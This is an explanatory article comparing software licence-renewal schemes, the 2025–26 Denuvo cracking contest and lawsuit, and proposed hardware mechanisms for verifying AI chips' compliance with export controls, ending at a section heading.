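Companies that sell software to businesses have mostly chosen longer intervals and softer penalties. Windows volume activation, for organisations with many computers, takes this approach furthest. According to Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning*, the customer runs a licence server (a KMS host) on its own network. The host activates with Microsoft, and the customer's other computers then renew with the host.

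This gives Microsoft little chance to notice a missing renewal. The host counts computers mainly to confirm that the network has enough to qualify (25 for ordinary PCs), and it stores only the 50 most recent contacts. In a company with 1,000 computers, these records can't show which ones have stopped making contact. The computers do still send Microsoft data about their activation unless the organisation opts out, according to Tenable's *CIS Microsoft Intune for Windows 11 v3.0.1 L2.audit*. But renewals never leave the site on a high-security network with no internet connection, which can have its own host that staff activate by telephone, according to Microsoft's *Evaluate Client Connectivity*.

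The penalty for not renewing is also weak. A computer that misses the 180-day limit enters what Microsoft's *Manage Privacy* calls notifications mode, in which Windows displays notices that it needs activating. Windows Vista originally lost functions if the customer didn't activate it, but Microsoft's *Taking the next step with Windows Vista SP1* announced that notices would replace this "Reduced Functionality Mode". TechRadar's *Microsoft damps down Vista 'kill switch'* suggested that a main reason was that the system had disabled some genuine copies. But CRN's *Microsoft Axes Vista Reduced Functionality Mode* quotes a Microsoft manager denying that the change was connected to recent faults in Windows Genuine Advantage, the licence check whose servers had failed in August 2007.

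Microsoft still uses a stricter cutoff for its subscription Office programs, Microsoft 365 Apps. Microsoft says they contact a server daily or whenever the user signs in, and that after 30 days offline, users can view and print documents but not edit them. The real delay may be longer. Oregon State University's *Office 365 licensing* (2019) reports that after IT staff revoked a licence, the programs had a 30-day grace period and then usually stopped "at some point well over 30 days". The staff based this on when complaints arrived and were still testing it. The delay occurred even though the server already listed the licence as revoked, so a documented interval may be only a rough guide to when a program stops.

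Adobe, which makes Photoshop and other design software, relies on reminders. Its programs try to check the licence every 30 days. According to Adobe's *Internet connectivity, offline grace period, and reminders*, customers with annual plans then have another 99 days if they stay offline. They see a reminder at day 30, another a month later, and daily reminders from day 99. After day 129, they can open the program one last time. In the notation above, T is 30 and g is 99, so a computer could go 129 days without checking in. However, Adobe's *Top questions* gives annual members only "up to 99 days" offline, and a customer complained in the forum thread *What is the actual policy for offline use* that the company's help pages contradict one another.

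Adobe has sold a licence for customers whose computers never connect to the internet. The programs stop working when the licence's token expires, 30 days after the customer's contract ends, but Adobe gets almost no information about their use. They activate without contacting Adobe, so it receives no data from the computers and can't count how many use the licence, as Adobe acknowledged in 2020. If someone opens a program on a connected computer, the program sends a code that identifies the customer's licence but not the machine. Adobe can then see that the customer has used an offline licence online, but still can't tell how many computers are running it.

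| Design | Time offline before the stop | Effect of the stop | Who could notice a missing renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One plan (withdrawn) | 24 hours, or 1 hour on another console | Games don't run | Microsoft |
| Microsoft 365 Apps | 30 days | Viewing and printing only | Microsoft |
| Adobe, annual plan | 99 or 129 days, depending on the page | Programs don't open | Adobe |
| Windows volume activation | 180 days | Notices | Mainly the customer's own staff |
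| Adobe offline licence | Until 30 days after the contract ends | Programs don't open | Nobody |

### The PlayStation timer of April 2026

In late April 2026, PlayStation owners noticed that newly bought downloads had a 30-day timer. Tom's Hardware's *Sony rolls out 30-day online DRM check-in for PlayStation digital games* (2026) reported that a console would have to connect at least once every 30 days or lose access to the game until it did. Sony's support service appeared to confirm this to several customers. Some of the anger arose because Sony had promoted the PlayStation 4 in 2013 as a console that didn't need to check in.

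Some owners removed the battery that powers the console's clock rather than wait a month to see what happened. CGMagazine's *PlayStation License Checks Confirmed, Requires Forced ‘Check Ins’ Online Every 30 Days* (2026) describes a test of four games by the YouTube channel Spawn Wave. Without the battery, the two games bought that week would not load, but the console did not block a download bought a month earlier or a game on disc. All four worked again once the console went online. The test showed that the new licences depended on the clock, but not that owners would have to renew them every month.

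Game File's *Sony clarifies recent PlayStation DRM update* reports that another owner, Andshrew, said a permanent licence replaced the timer when the console connected some time after the purchase. He believed the change happened no sooner than 15 days after the purchase. Sony then told Game File that it required one online check after a purchase, "after which no further check-ins are needed". It gave GameSpot almost the same statement, according to Co (2026), in *PlayStation DRM Now Requires One-Time Online Check, as Sony Clarifies Situation*. Andshrew's test supports Sony's statement. If that statement is accurate, the fear of monthly check-ins was mistaken.

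Sony has not said why it introduced the timer. Some users suspect that people were buying games, taking their consoles offline and claiming refunds while keeping a working copy. PlayStation customers have 14 days to request a refund, so a permanent licence that arrives on day 15 would fit this theory. A 30-day token would make a refunded copy stop working within about a month, even if the console never reconnected. But outsiders have inferred this from the timing, and Sony has neither confirmed nor denied it.

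Sony's statement also doesn't say when the check must happen. If the 15-day figure is right, an owner who connects on day ten and then moves to a house with no internet could still lose the game when the timer runs out. Game File asked Sony about the figure but had no answer when it published.

### What short intervals cost honest users

A short renewal interval lets a maker withdraw permission quickly. If an employee leaves, a customer gets a refund or an owner sells a game, the old copy stops within T + g, provided the check is intact. Shortening T from 180 days to one doesn't stop a program that someone has altered to ignore the date, but it makes every honest customer connect 180 times as often. The maker may notice the altered copy's missing renewal sooner, but that only helps if the maker can follow it up.

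Online renewal mostly inconveniences people with poor connections. Microsoft lets some business customers stay offline for 180 days instead of 30, and says this is meant for users in secure environments, in remote locations and on field trips. If a computer can't connect within that time, Microsoft says an administrator can generate a new licence on a second computer and copy it across. The licence still expires unless it is renewed, and the user's computer doesn't have to connect, but staff must spend time on each machine.

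Short renewal intervals also make a maker's server failures more harmful. If consoles with 24-hour tokens renewed only at expiry, at times spread evenly through the day, a two-hour failure would lock about 8% of them. With 30-day tokens, it would lock 0.3%. Early renewal reduces both figures, because most consoles would still have time left on their tokens when the servers failed.

If the maker closes its servers for good, every legitimate copy stops working within T + g. The maker can prevent this by issuing permanent licences first or removing the check in a final update, but customers can't force it to do either. Sony's single check is much safer because a game with a permanent licence no longer needs the server. A game still on its 30-day timer when the servers closed would be lost.

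## How crackers and Denuvo answered each other in 2025 and 2026

The 14-day renewal interval comes from the contest between crackers and Denuvo, a protection system that publishers have added to PC games since 2014. Its maker, an Austrian company also called Denuvo, is owned by Irdeto. The system checks that nobody has altered the game and that the customer has activated it on that computer. According to *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* (Tom's Hardware), a game normally contacts Denuvo's servers at its first launch and doesn't need to do so again until the computer's hardware or software changes. Between activations, Denuvo relies on checks that run on the customer's computer.

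Publishers use Denuvo mainly to delay piracy. TorrentFreak reported in March 2026 that Irdeto knows it can't defeat piracy but wants games to stay uncracked for weeks, because publishers make most of their sales soon after release. For example, Capcom's *Resident Evil Requiem*, released on 27 February 2026, sold five million copies in five days and another million by 16 March, according to Maruccia's *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack*. About 83% of its sales in the first two and a half weeks therefore came in the first five days.

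### Bypasses and cracks

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* distinguishes cracks from bypasses, though people often call any pirated game "cracked". A crack changes the game's own code to remove or disable the protection. A bypass leaves the game mostly intact, with its checks still running, and uses separate software to feed those checks false information.

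Cracking Denuvo could take months because someone had to work out how the protection was built into each game. In late 2025, a group called DenuvOwO and a collective called MKDev developed a bypass that avoided most of this work. It used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and can control the information that software above it receives about the computer. Denuvo's checks still ran, but the information they received made the pirated copy look legitimate. Altered Xbox 360 disc drives had worked in much the same way.

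A new online check can help the publisher more against a bypass than against a crack. Suppose an update makes the game require a fresh signed response from a server. A bypass leaves that check in place, so its developers have to find a response the game will accept, and they can't forge the server's signature. A cracker doesn't need to forge it, because they can change the game so that it never requests the response or continues regardless of what it receives.

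Sources disagree about whether the cracks removed Denuvo or only disabled it. Most of the recent cracks came from an anonymous person who uses the name voices38. Maruccia describes voices38's version of *Requiem* as free of Denuvo, while DSOGaming maintains that Denuvo still runs in the background of these cracks. The difference matters for the game's speed, but either way the game no longer needs a valid licence.

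### How the list of unbroken games reached zero

A bypassed copy of *Requiem* appeared within hours of the game's release. TorrentFreak reported that *Crimson Desert* and *Life is Strange: Reunion* also leaked on the day they came out, and that the method worked on older games that had long resisted cracking.

To use the bypass, people had to turn off important Windows security features and give an anonymous group's software deep control of their computers. The bypass also ran badly on some Intel processors. FitGirl, a well-known distributor of pirated games, at first refused to publish bypassed copies. After the bypass's developers reduced the number of security features that users had to disable, FitGirl began to publish the copies with a warning label and promised to replace them with cracks where possible.

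voices38 released a crack of *Requiem* about six weeks after the game came out, according to DSOGaming. Before the bypass, a delay of that length would have protected the most valuable part of the sales period. Yet *Requiem* became the fastest-selling game in its series even though pirates had it on the first day. This is weak evidence that early piracy did little damage, because nobody knows how many copies Capcom would otherwise have sold, and the total apparently includes console versions, which the bypass didn't affect.

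In April 2026 pirates announced that no Denuvo game remained unbroken. Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, explains that the claim rests on a list kept by CrackWatch, a Reddit forum about game piracy. The list counts a bypass the same as a crack, and *Denuvo, 2K Games Add 14-Day Online Check-Ins To Counter Piracy* notes that far more games had been bypassed than cracked. So in most of the games, Denuvo's own code was still running.

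Tom's Hardware limited the headline claim to single-player games, and Maruccia found that some virtual-reality games still lacked what pirates would consider a proper release. A new game or a stronger version of Denuvo could also put an entry back on the list.

### The reported 14-day tokens

At about the same time, Denuvo and the publisher 2K Games reportedly added a check to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. According to VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*, these games now needed a new licence token every 14 days.

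The evidence that Denuvo and 2K added 14-day online check-ins is weaker than the number of articles suggests. *Denuvo, 2K Games Add 14-Day Online Check-Ins To Counter Piracy* traces the claim to an X account called Pirat_Nation, which cited "recent reports" without naming any. Tom's Hardware repeated it, and VGC relied on Tom's Hardware. LevelUp's *PlayStation no sería el único en implementar DRM en compras digitales* noted that 2K had made no official statement, and neither 2K nor Irdeto seems to have confirmed the claim since. Irdeto had told TorrentFreak in March that it was preparing stronger versions for the affected games, but did not say what would change.

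The best support for the claim comes from a Reddit user who claimed to represent the piracy group DenuvOwO. The user disputed that the tokens worked against the bypass, but treated them as a real feature that the group had already dealt with.

Tom's Hardware had said that the bypass could not imitate the new check, because the answer had to come from Denuvo's servers. The Reddit user replied that this was "far from the truth". According to the user, DenuvOwO had updated its versions of the three games, and of *TopSpin 2K25*, so that each game saw a false date on which its old token was still valid.

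If that is accurate, Tom's Hardware was right that the bypass couldn't produce a new token but wrong to conclude that it needed one. The bypass would in effect have set the clock back, which Microsoft's trusted clocks are meant to prevent, and the only sign of it on Denuvo's servers would be a missing renewal.

No independent test of either claim seems to exist, and the Reddit user had an obvious interest in making the bypass look unbeaten. Later reports give only indirect evidence. PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO выпустили обновления гипервизор-взломов для Monster Hunter Stories 3 и NBA 2K26* reported that the group had released an updated bypass for *NBA 2K26*, which suggests that the new check had not stopped the group permanently. The same site's *Irdeto теряет клиентов* reported that the next game in the series, *NBA 2K27*, was the first in several years to come out without Denuvo. 2K may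 have decided that the protection was no longer worth paying for, or it may have had other reasons.

Customers with genuine copies would notice the tokens whether or not they stopped any pirates. VGC gave the example of someone who takes a Steam Deck, a handheld PC, on a trip after not playing for two weeks and can't start the game without a connection. Customers also depend on Denuvo to keep its servers running. In November 2021 several games that used Denuvo stopped working, reportedly because the company had let one of its web addresses expire.

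Irdeto could require a new licence token more often. TorrentFreak discussed FitGirl's suggestion of daily licence checks, but thought they would annoy paying players and might be bypassed too. If each token were valid for only one launch, old tokens would be useless, but the code that checks them would still be on the pirate's computer, where a cracker could alter it.

### Permission from a server and work done by a server

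A crack can defeat this kind of online check because the game already has everything it needs to run except permission. The result is different when the server does some of the game's processing.

Suppose a racing game checks the player's licence with a server and then runs entirely on the player's computer. A cracker who removes the check has the whole game. If a second hypothetical game relies on a server to control the rival cars, removing the server request leaves the player with an empty track. To restore the races, someone would have to write software to drive the cars, which is a different and often much larger job than disabling a check.

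Online multiplayer gives publishers a similar advantage because their servers control who can join a match. This protection is strong, but a determined group can sometimes replace a server, as Pretendo Network has done for some of Nintendo's discontinued services.

Film licences fall somewhere in between, because the server supplies the decryption key but has nothing left to withhold after that. A server that controls the rival cars has to run throughout every race, so the publisher can cut a player off at any time. But the publisher also has to pay for those servers for as long as people play, and an honest customer can't race without a connection.

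### The lawsuit of September 2026

Cracks had become more frequent by late summer. Notebookcheck reported that on 5 and 6 September, voices38 released cracks for five games in about a day, including *Star Wars Outlaws* and *Persona 3 Reload*. A second cracker, 0xZeOn, released a crack for *Far Cry 5*.

Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California on 14 September over cracks of 26 games. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the games, so it couldn't sue for ordinary copyright infringement. It relied instead on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that prohibits breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work and lets anyone harmed by the breach sue. Denuvo asked for damages and an order that would also cover games not yet released. The court has not tested Denuvo's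 allegations.

This appears to be Denuvo's first case against a cracker in an American court. In 2018 it took legal action in Bulgaria against a cracker known as Voksi, whom the authorities arrested. This time it didn't know whom it was suing. Its complaint lists a Discord user ID, a Reddit account and seven accounts on the Steam game store that it believes belong to voices38. According to VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker*, Valve and Reddit told Denuvo that they couldn't share account details without a legal order, and Discord didn't reply. Denuvo then asked the court for permission to demand the information. The court had not ruled by early October.

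voices38 answered the lawsuit on Reddit with the words "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal," as VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026) reported. DenuvOwO reacted differently. The complaint didn't name the group, but on 28 September TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that it had shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern. GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* credits DenuvOwO with bypasses for more than 60 games. CS.RIN.RU, the forum where many of them first appeared, removed its links to them and banned some of the group's members, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands*.

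The lawsuit may have slowed voices38 as well. Tamindir's *Denuvo, Oyunları Crack'leyen Hacker'ın Peşine Düştü*, citing TorrentFreak, reported in October that voices38 had released nothing since the suit. Tom's Hardware had written earlier, in its article on DenuvOwO, that voices38 was still releasing games. The later account is probably right, since the releases that some outlets took as defiance seem to date from early September, before Denuvo filed its complaint. Nobody has confirmed that the lawsuit was the cause.

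Other crackers carried on, and in late September a long-established group called RUNE released a crack of *Assassin's Creed Mirage*, which was already on Denuvo's list of 26, apparently to show that it could remove the protection completely. The game's main program file shrank from 496 to 102 megabytes. Tom's Hardware also expects other people to be able to reproduce DenuvOwO's bypass fairly easily, because the group built it from common open-source tools. Even if a lawsuit discourages the people who make a tool, it can't withdraw the copies and knowledge they have already shared.

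### How Denuvo learned of the cracks

A cracked game that runs offline sends no data to Denuvo. The company could still list 26 broken games because the person who broke them had published the cracks. GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool* quotes Denuvo's allegation that voices38 "announced, posted, or disclosed online" how to get round the protection. The *Requiem* release had the cracker's name in its title, and CrackWatch kept a running list that Irdeto could also read.

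Denuvo can learn from public releases which games have been cracked, and its engineers can download a crack to study how it works. They can't learn from a release who is playing the pirated copies. A reader commenting under Tom's Hardware's April article guessed that the 14-day check was partly meant to count pirates by recording the internet addresses of copies that failed it. That could work for copies that still contact the server, but a fully cracked game never needs to, and neither does a copy that still treats its old token as valid.

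Check-ins may have helped Denuvo search for the cracker himself. Crackers usually start with a genuine copy of a game, and Van der Sar points out that Steam purchases come with payment details. The seven Steam accounts show almost no ordinary activity, and Tamindir reports TorrentFreak's view that Denuvo probably connected them with voices38 through the cracking itself. If the cracker activated those copies normally, Denuvo's servers would have a record. Denuvo has not said publicly whether it used such records.

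This kind of detection depends on the cracker wanting an audience. voices38 and DenuvOwO made cracks for other people to download, and both had reputations to maintain. Someone who cracked a program for his own use, or for a single customer who paid for silence, would have no reason to publish the crack, so it would not appear on CrackWatch's list or in Denuvo's complaint.

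## How AI chips could be made to prove compliance

Unlike voices38, a company that defeats a control on its own AI chips has strong reason to hide it. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed chips that produce evidence about themselves, or that stop working if they don't have permission to run.

Most of these proposals use attestation, location verification or offline licensing, often in combination. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how each would work and how a chip's owner might attack it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Those ratings are based on published papers rather than tests on chips, so they are a better guide to what engineers think they can build than to what would survive an attack.

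### Attestation

An AI chip would attest to its firmware much as a console or PC can, by signing a fingerprint of it with a private key that the chip's owner can't read. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, the factory fuses the keys into the silicon. Ideally, the chip prepares its report in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the owner can't inspect or alter. The authority then compares the fingerprint with those of approved firmware.

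The authority learns from this that a particular genuine chip was running particular firmware. If the chip also has a meter, the report can include how much computing the chip has done. O'Gara and colleagues think this could be useful for laws that require developers to report very large training runs. An American order, since revoked, set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

It is much harder to learn what the computing was for. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But that result came from cloud data centres where nobody was trying to disguise their work, and researchers have not systematically tested the software on customers who do.

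The authority also needs to know which chips a company used for training. Suppose a company trains a model with 20,000 chips, using 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but submits reports from only 12,000 of the chips. The reports are all genuine, but they add up to only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the old American threshold.

If the owner alters the firmware, the chip should either refuse to start or report a fingerprint that the authority doesn't recognise. It is more dangerous if the owner extracts the private key, which lets him sign any report on an ordinary computer, or tampers with the meter, which gets him a valid signature on a false number.

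A chip that never connects to a network sends no reports itself, but staff at a closed data centre could carry its signed reports out as files on a disk. As with software renewals, the authority would notice a missing report only if it kept a list of chips and set a deadline for reporting.

Ansari concludes that attestation strong enough for regulators still needs research. One reason given is that the isolated environment on current AI chips can't yet cover work spread over several chips, and a large training run uses thousands. That limit comes from an older paper about the H100's generation and may be out of date, because the newer Blackwell chips have expanded attestation features, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

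### Location verification

A government that restricts chip exports mostly wants to know which country a chip is in. The chip could report its own position, but an owner can fake satellite-navigation signals. Most proposals therefore measure how quickly the chip answers a message.

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and records how long the reply took. Several landmarks can repeat the test to narrow down where the chip could be.

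Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge left, the signal spent at most five milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

With the landmark in Singapore, this result rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, but not Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur might get a reply in two milliseconds, which would put the chip within 200 km of that city and exclude both Singapore and Jakarta. The authority still couldn't tell which building the chip is in.

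The true distance is usually shorter than the calculated maximum, because the chip takes time to sign, cables rarely run straight and busy networks add delays. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of where the chip is. If a reply reached the Singapore landmark 40 milliseconds after the request, the chip could be in Singapore on a poor connection or anywhere else within 4,000 km, including much of China. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden place when the measurements can't rule that out. Smugglers would then gain nothing by slowing their replies, but honest owners with bad connections would also come under suspicion. Repeating the test helps these owners, because one fast reply is enough to rule out the distant places.

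Some methods narrow the location estimate by allowing for a region's usual network delays, but a smuggler with a faster connection can exploit this. Suppose the authority assumes that traffic covers only 100 km per millisecond because local cables take long detours. A smuggler in Shenzhen who rents a direct fibre to Singapore could answer a server there with a round trip of 26 milliseconds. The authority would calculate a distance of 1,300 km and wrongly place the chip outside China. With the physical limit of 200 km per millisecond, it would calculate 2,600 km, which is far enough to include Shenzhen. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious authority would widen the circle in the first example to 1,500 km.

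The location test depends on both the speed of light and the secrecy of the chip's private key. An owner who can copy the key from a smuggled chip can put it on another device near the landmark and have that device respond instead. Altering the chip in other ways may not affect the result, since a chip that breaks some other rule can still report its location correctly. An attacker could also flood the landmarks with traffic or tamper with their clocks.

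If the chip never connects, the authority learns nothing about where it is. A successful test shows only where the chip was when it replied, and the owner could ship it abroad the next day. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Location verification is nevertheless the closest of the three to practical use. Ansari rates the software version as "near-term" and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Versions with strong protection against tampering would take longer.

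### Offline licensing

Offline licensing makes the chip itself stop, whereas attestation and location verification produce information that someone then has to act on. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the most concrete early design, intended to be the simplest version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The design is a proposal, and the paper doesn't report a working prototype.

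The owner first sends the chips' identification numbers to a regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator may ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for. If it approves, it signs a small licence file for each chip. The file contains the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work.

The chip looks for a licence when it starts and whenever its allowance runs out. It accepts one only if:

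- the chip number in the licence matches its own;
- the licence number is higher than any it has used before;
- the allowance is a sensible figure, for example not negative;
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer has built into the firmware.

The chip then permanently records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter that counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If there is none, it stays halted.

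Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in about 7.7 days. Because the chip counts cycles rather than time, it doesn't need a trusted clock, and giving it a false date, as DenuvOwO reportedly did with games, would have no effect. Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power. A thief who unplugs a chip loses the rest of its current licence, but if he also took four unused licences for it, he could run it for another month.

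All of this depends on a few hardware features, which the paper ranks by importance.

| Hardware feature | What an owner could do without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that firmware is genuine and not an older version | Install firmware with no licence check | High |
| Permanent memory that he can't easily change | Reuse old licences, or use one on many chips | High, unless the chip asks for new permission at every start |
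| Attestation of firmware version and licence use | Keep flawed firmware or hoard licences unnoticed | Medium |
| Several meters that check one another | Slow or stop a single meter | Medium |
| Seals that show tampering, or parts that resist it | Open the chip without an inspector noticing | Medium |

Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 already has the two most important features. The amount of free permanent memory is less clear, but he guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If a chip had 100 free bits and each licence used one, licences of 7.7 days would last just over two years. For the chip to run for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, which would also let a thief use a stolen chip for longer.

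The regulator learns which chips the owner wants to run and whatever he says about them in his application. It doesn't learn what the chips computed, or even whether he used the licences, unless it also asks for attestation.

If an owner disables the halting mechanism or the meter, the chip keeps running, and he can still request licences as usual so that the regulator sees nothing odd. Theft of the regulator's private key would do more damage, because anyone who had it could issue licences for every chip in the scheme. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators to reduce this risk.

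Offline licensing is the only one of the three mechanisms that restricts a chip that never connects. If its lock still works, the chip stops when its allowance and stored licences run out, unless staff load more licences by hand.

Petrie thought that a manufacturer could have a robust firmware version ready in about six months and in use within a year. He conceded that it would be vulnerable to physical attacks, but expected these to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

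Later assessments are more cautious. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, a commercial service that sells licences to unlock processor functions, as evidence that the basic idea works. But they describe research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent", and leave open whether the start-up checks on current chips are good enough and how anyone would manage licences for hundreds of thousands of chips. A government that secretly bypassed the licensing on its AI chips might gain a military advantage, so it would presumably try much harder to cheat than an Intel customer who wanted to save some money.

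Ansari, writing two years after Petrie, still lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that need research. One design, also by Petrie, would spread thousands of small licence checks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand checks of 40,000 transistors each would use about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that controls built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Petrie's one-year figure is consistent with this because it is for a weaker version on existing chips.

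Licensing also faces the political objection that whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's data centres by refusing to renew them. Requiring several governments to agree would spread that power, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, already does some of this. Data-centre operators install the software to monitor their Nvidia chips. It collects telemetry, meaning routine operating data, and reports on the chips' condition, integrity and inventory. Before its release, an Nvidia official told reporters that it would use the chips' built-in security functions and estimate their location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World.

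The software has no licensing function in any of these descriptions. Nvidia says its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", as quoted in *The Chip Security Act* from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. China's cybersecurity regulator had asked the company whether location features could give the United States hidden access.

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use it, so that it can verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the rule covers providers that specialise in AI computing. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs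 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties will apply.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about as many as one large training cluster contains: O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses. The covered chips are also probably the least suspicious, because until November their owners had volunteered them.

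The new rule could help more by revealing when chips are unaccounted for. If Nvidia has sold a provider 10,000 chips and only 9,200 appear in the software, Nvidia can ask about the other 800, though some may be broken or still in boxes. But Nvidia can make that comparison only for customers it requires to take part, and a smuggler can buy through someone else.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

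The main American bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. Press reports differ on whether it would require tracking technology, probably because the bill has changed. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) says bills before Congress would require location trackers on some chips.

The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce Department to make exporters fit chips with mechanisms "that implement location verification", according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 was broader. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the possible mechanisms as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers.

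The bill's House sponsor offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 28 June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Timed location checks, regular audits at the customer's site and "attestations" would all qualify. An attestation here is a reliable company's statement that it can account for all its chips, not a report signed by a chip.

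Under this text the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and could choose different ones for different regions and companies. It might require location checks in countries with a lot of smuggling and accept audits elsewhere. The department would have a year from enactment to issue its final rule. The rule could require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but only after they have had a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault, similar to a grace period in software licensing.

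The amendment says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or location technology that needs physical changes to the chip. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say the bill forbids kill switches. The wording is arguably weaker, since not requiring something is different from banning it. Either way, the bill does not require anything like offline licensing.

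It does order research on circumvention. The department would have to estimate each year, for several years, how much it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. Regulators need this figure most, and none of the proposals above provides it.

By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final package, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bill had changed little. As of 4 December 2026, Congress still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it before the act could become law.

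### Whether the industry can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the bill and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors it, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), a summary of that interview, adds that, according to Foster, they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

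Nvidia has told Reuters that the Fleet Intelligence software can show which country a chip is in. This supports Foster on the narrower point, since country-level location is evidently feasible when the customer cooperates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a claim from two sources that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. But Alphabet owns both the chips and the tracking system, so its experience is little evidence that tracking would work on an owner who wants to deceive the tracker.

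Infobae reports that a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found timed location checks to be the cheapest of the bill's options. MIT Technology Review judged them the hardest to evade. This is plausible if the alternative is a company's own statement, but less obviously so if it is a surprise audit, since an inspector can count chips that never connect.

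Other objections would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that adding location checks would make chips less secure. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that trade groups say compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and hand business to Chinese competitors. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* says that Nvidia and its rival AMD sought changes to the bill. These companies would lose sales under strict rules, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them.

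### Foster's plan for operating licences

Under the Chip Security Act, the government could learn that a chip has been smuggled, but the Act would not stop the chip from working. Foster wants to go further, and in May 2025 he was already proposing that chips should not start without the proper export licence. Tom's Hardware described this as much harder than locating chips.

He now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Infobae's summary omits the most important detail, which is whether the chip would contact a server or check a signed licence locally. Contacting a server would give the authority a regular check-in, but data centres without an internet connection would need an exemption. Those data centres could take part if the check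 were local, as in Petrie's design, but the authority would see much less of what happens inside them.

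## Which lessons from consoles hold for AI chips

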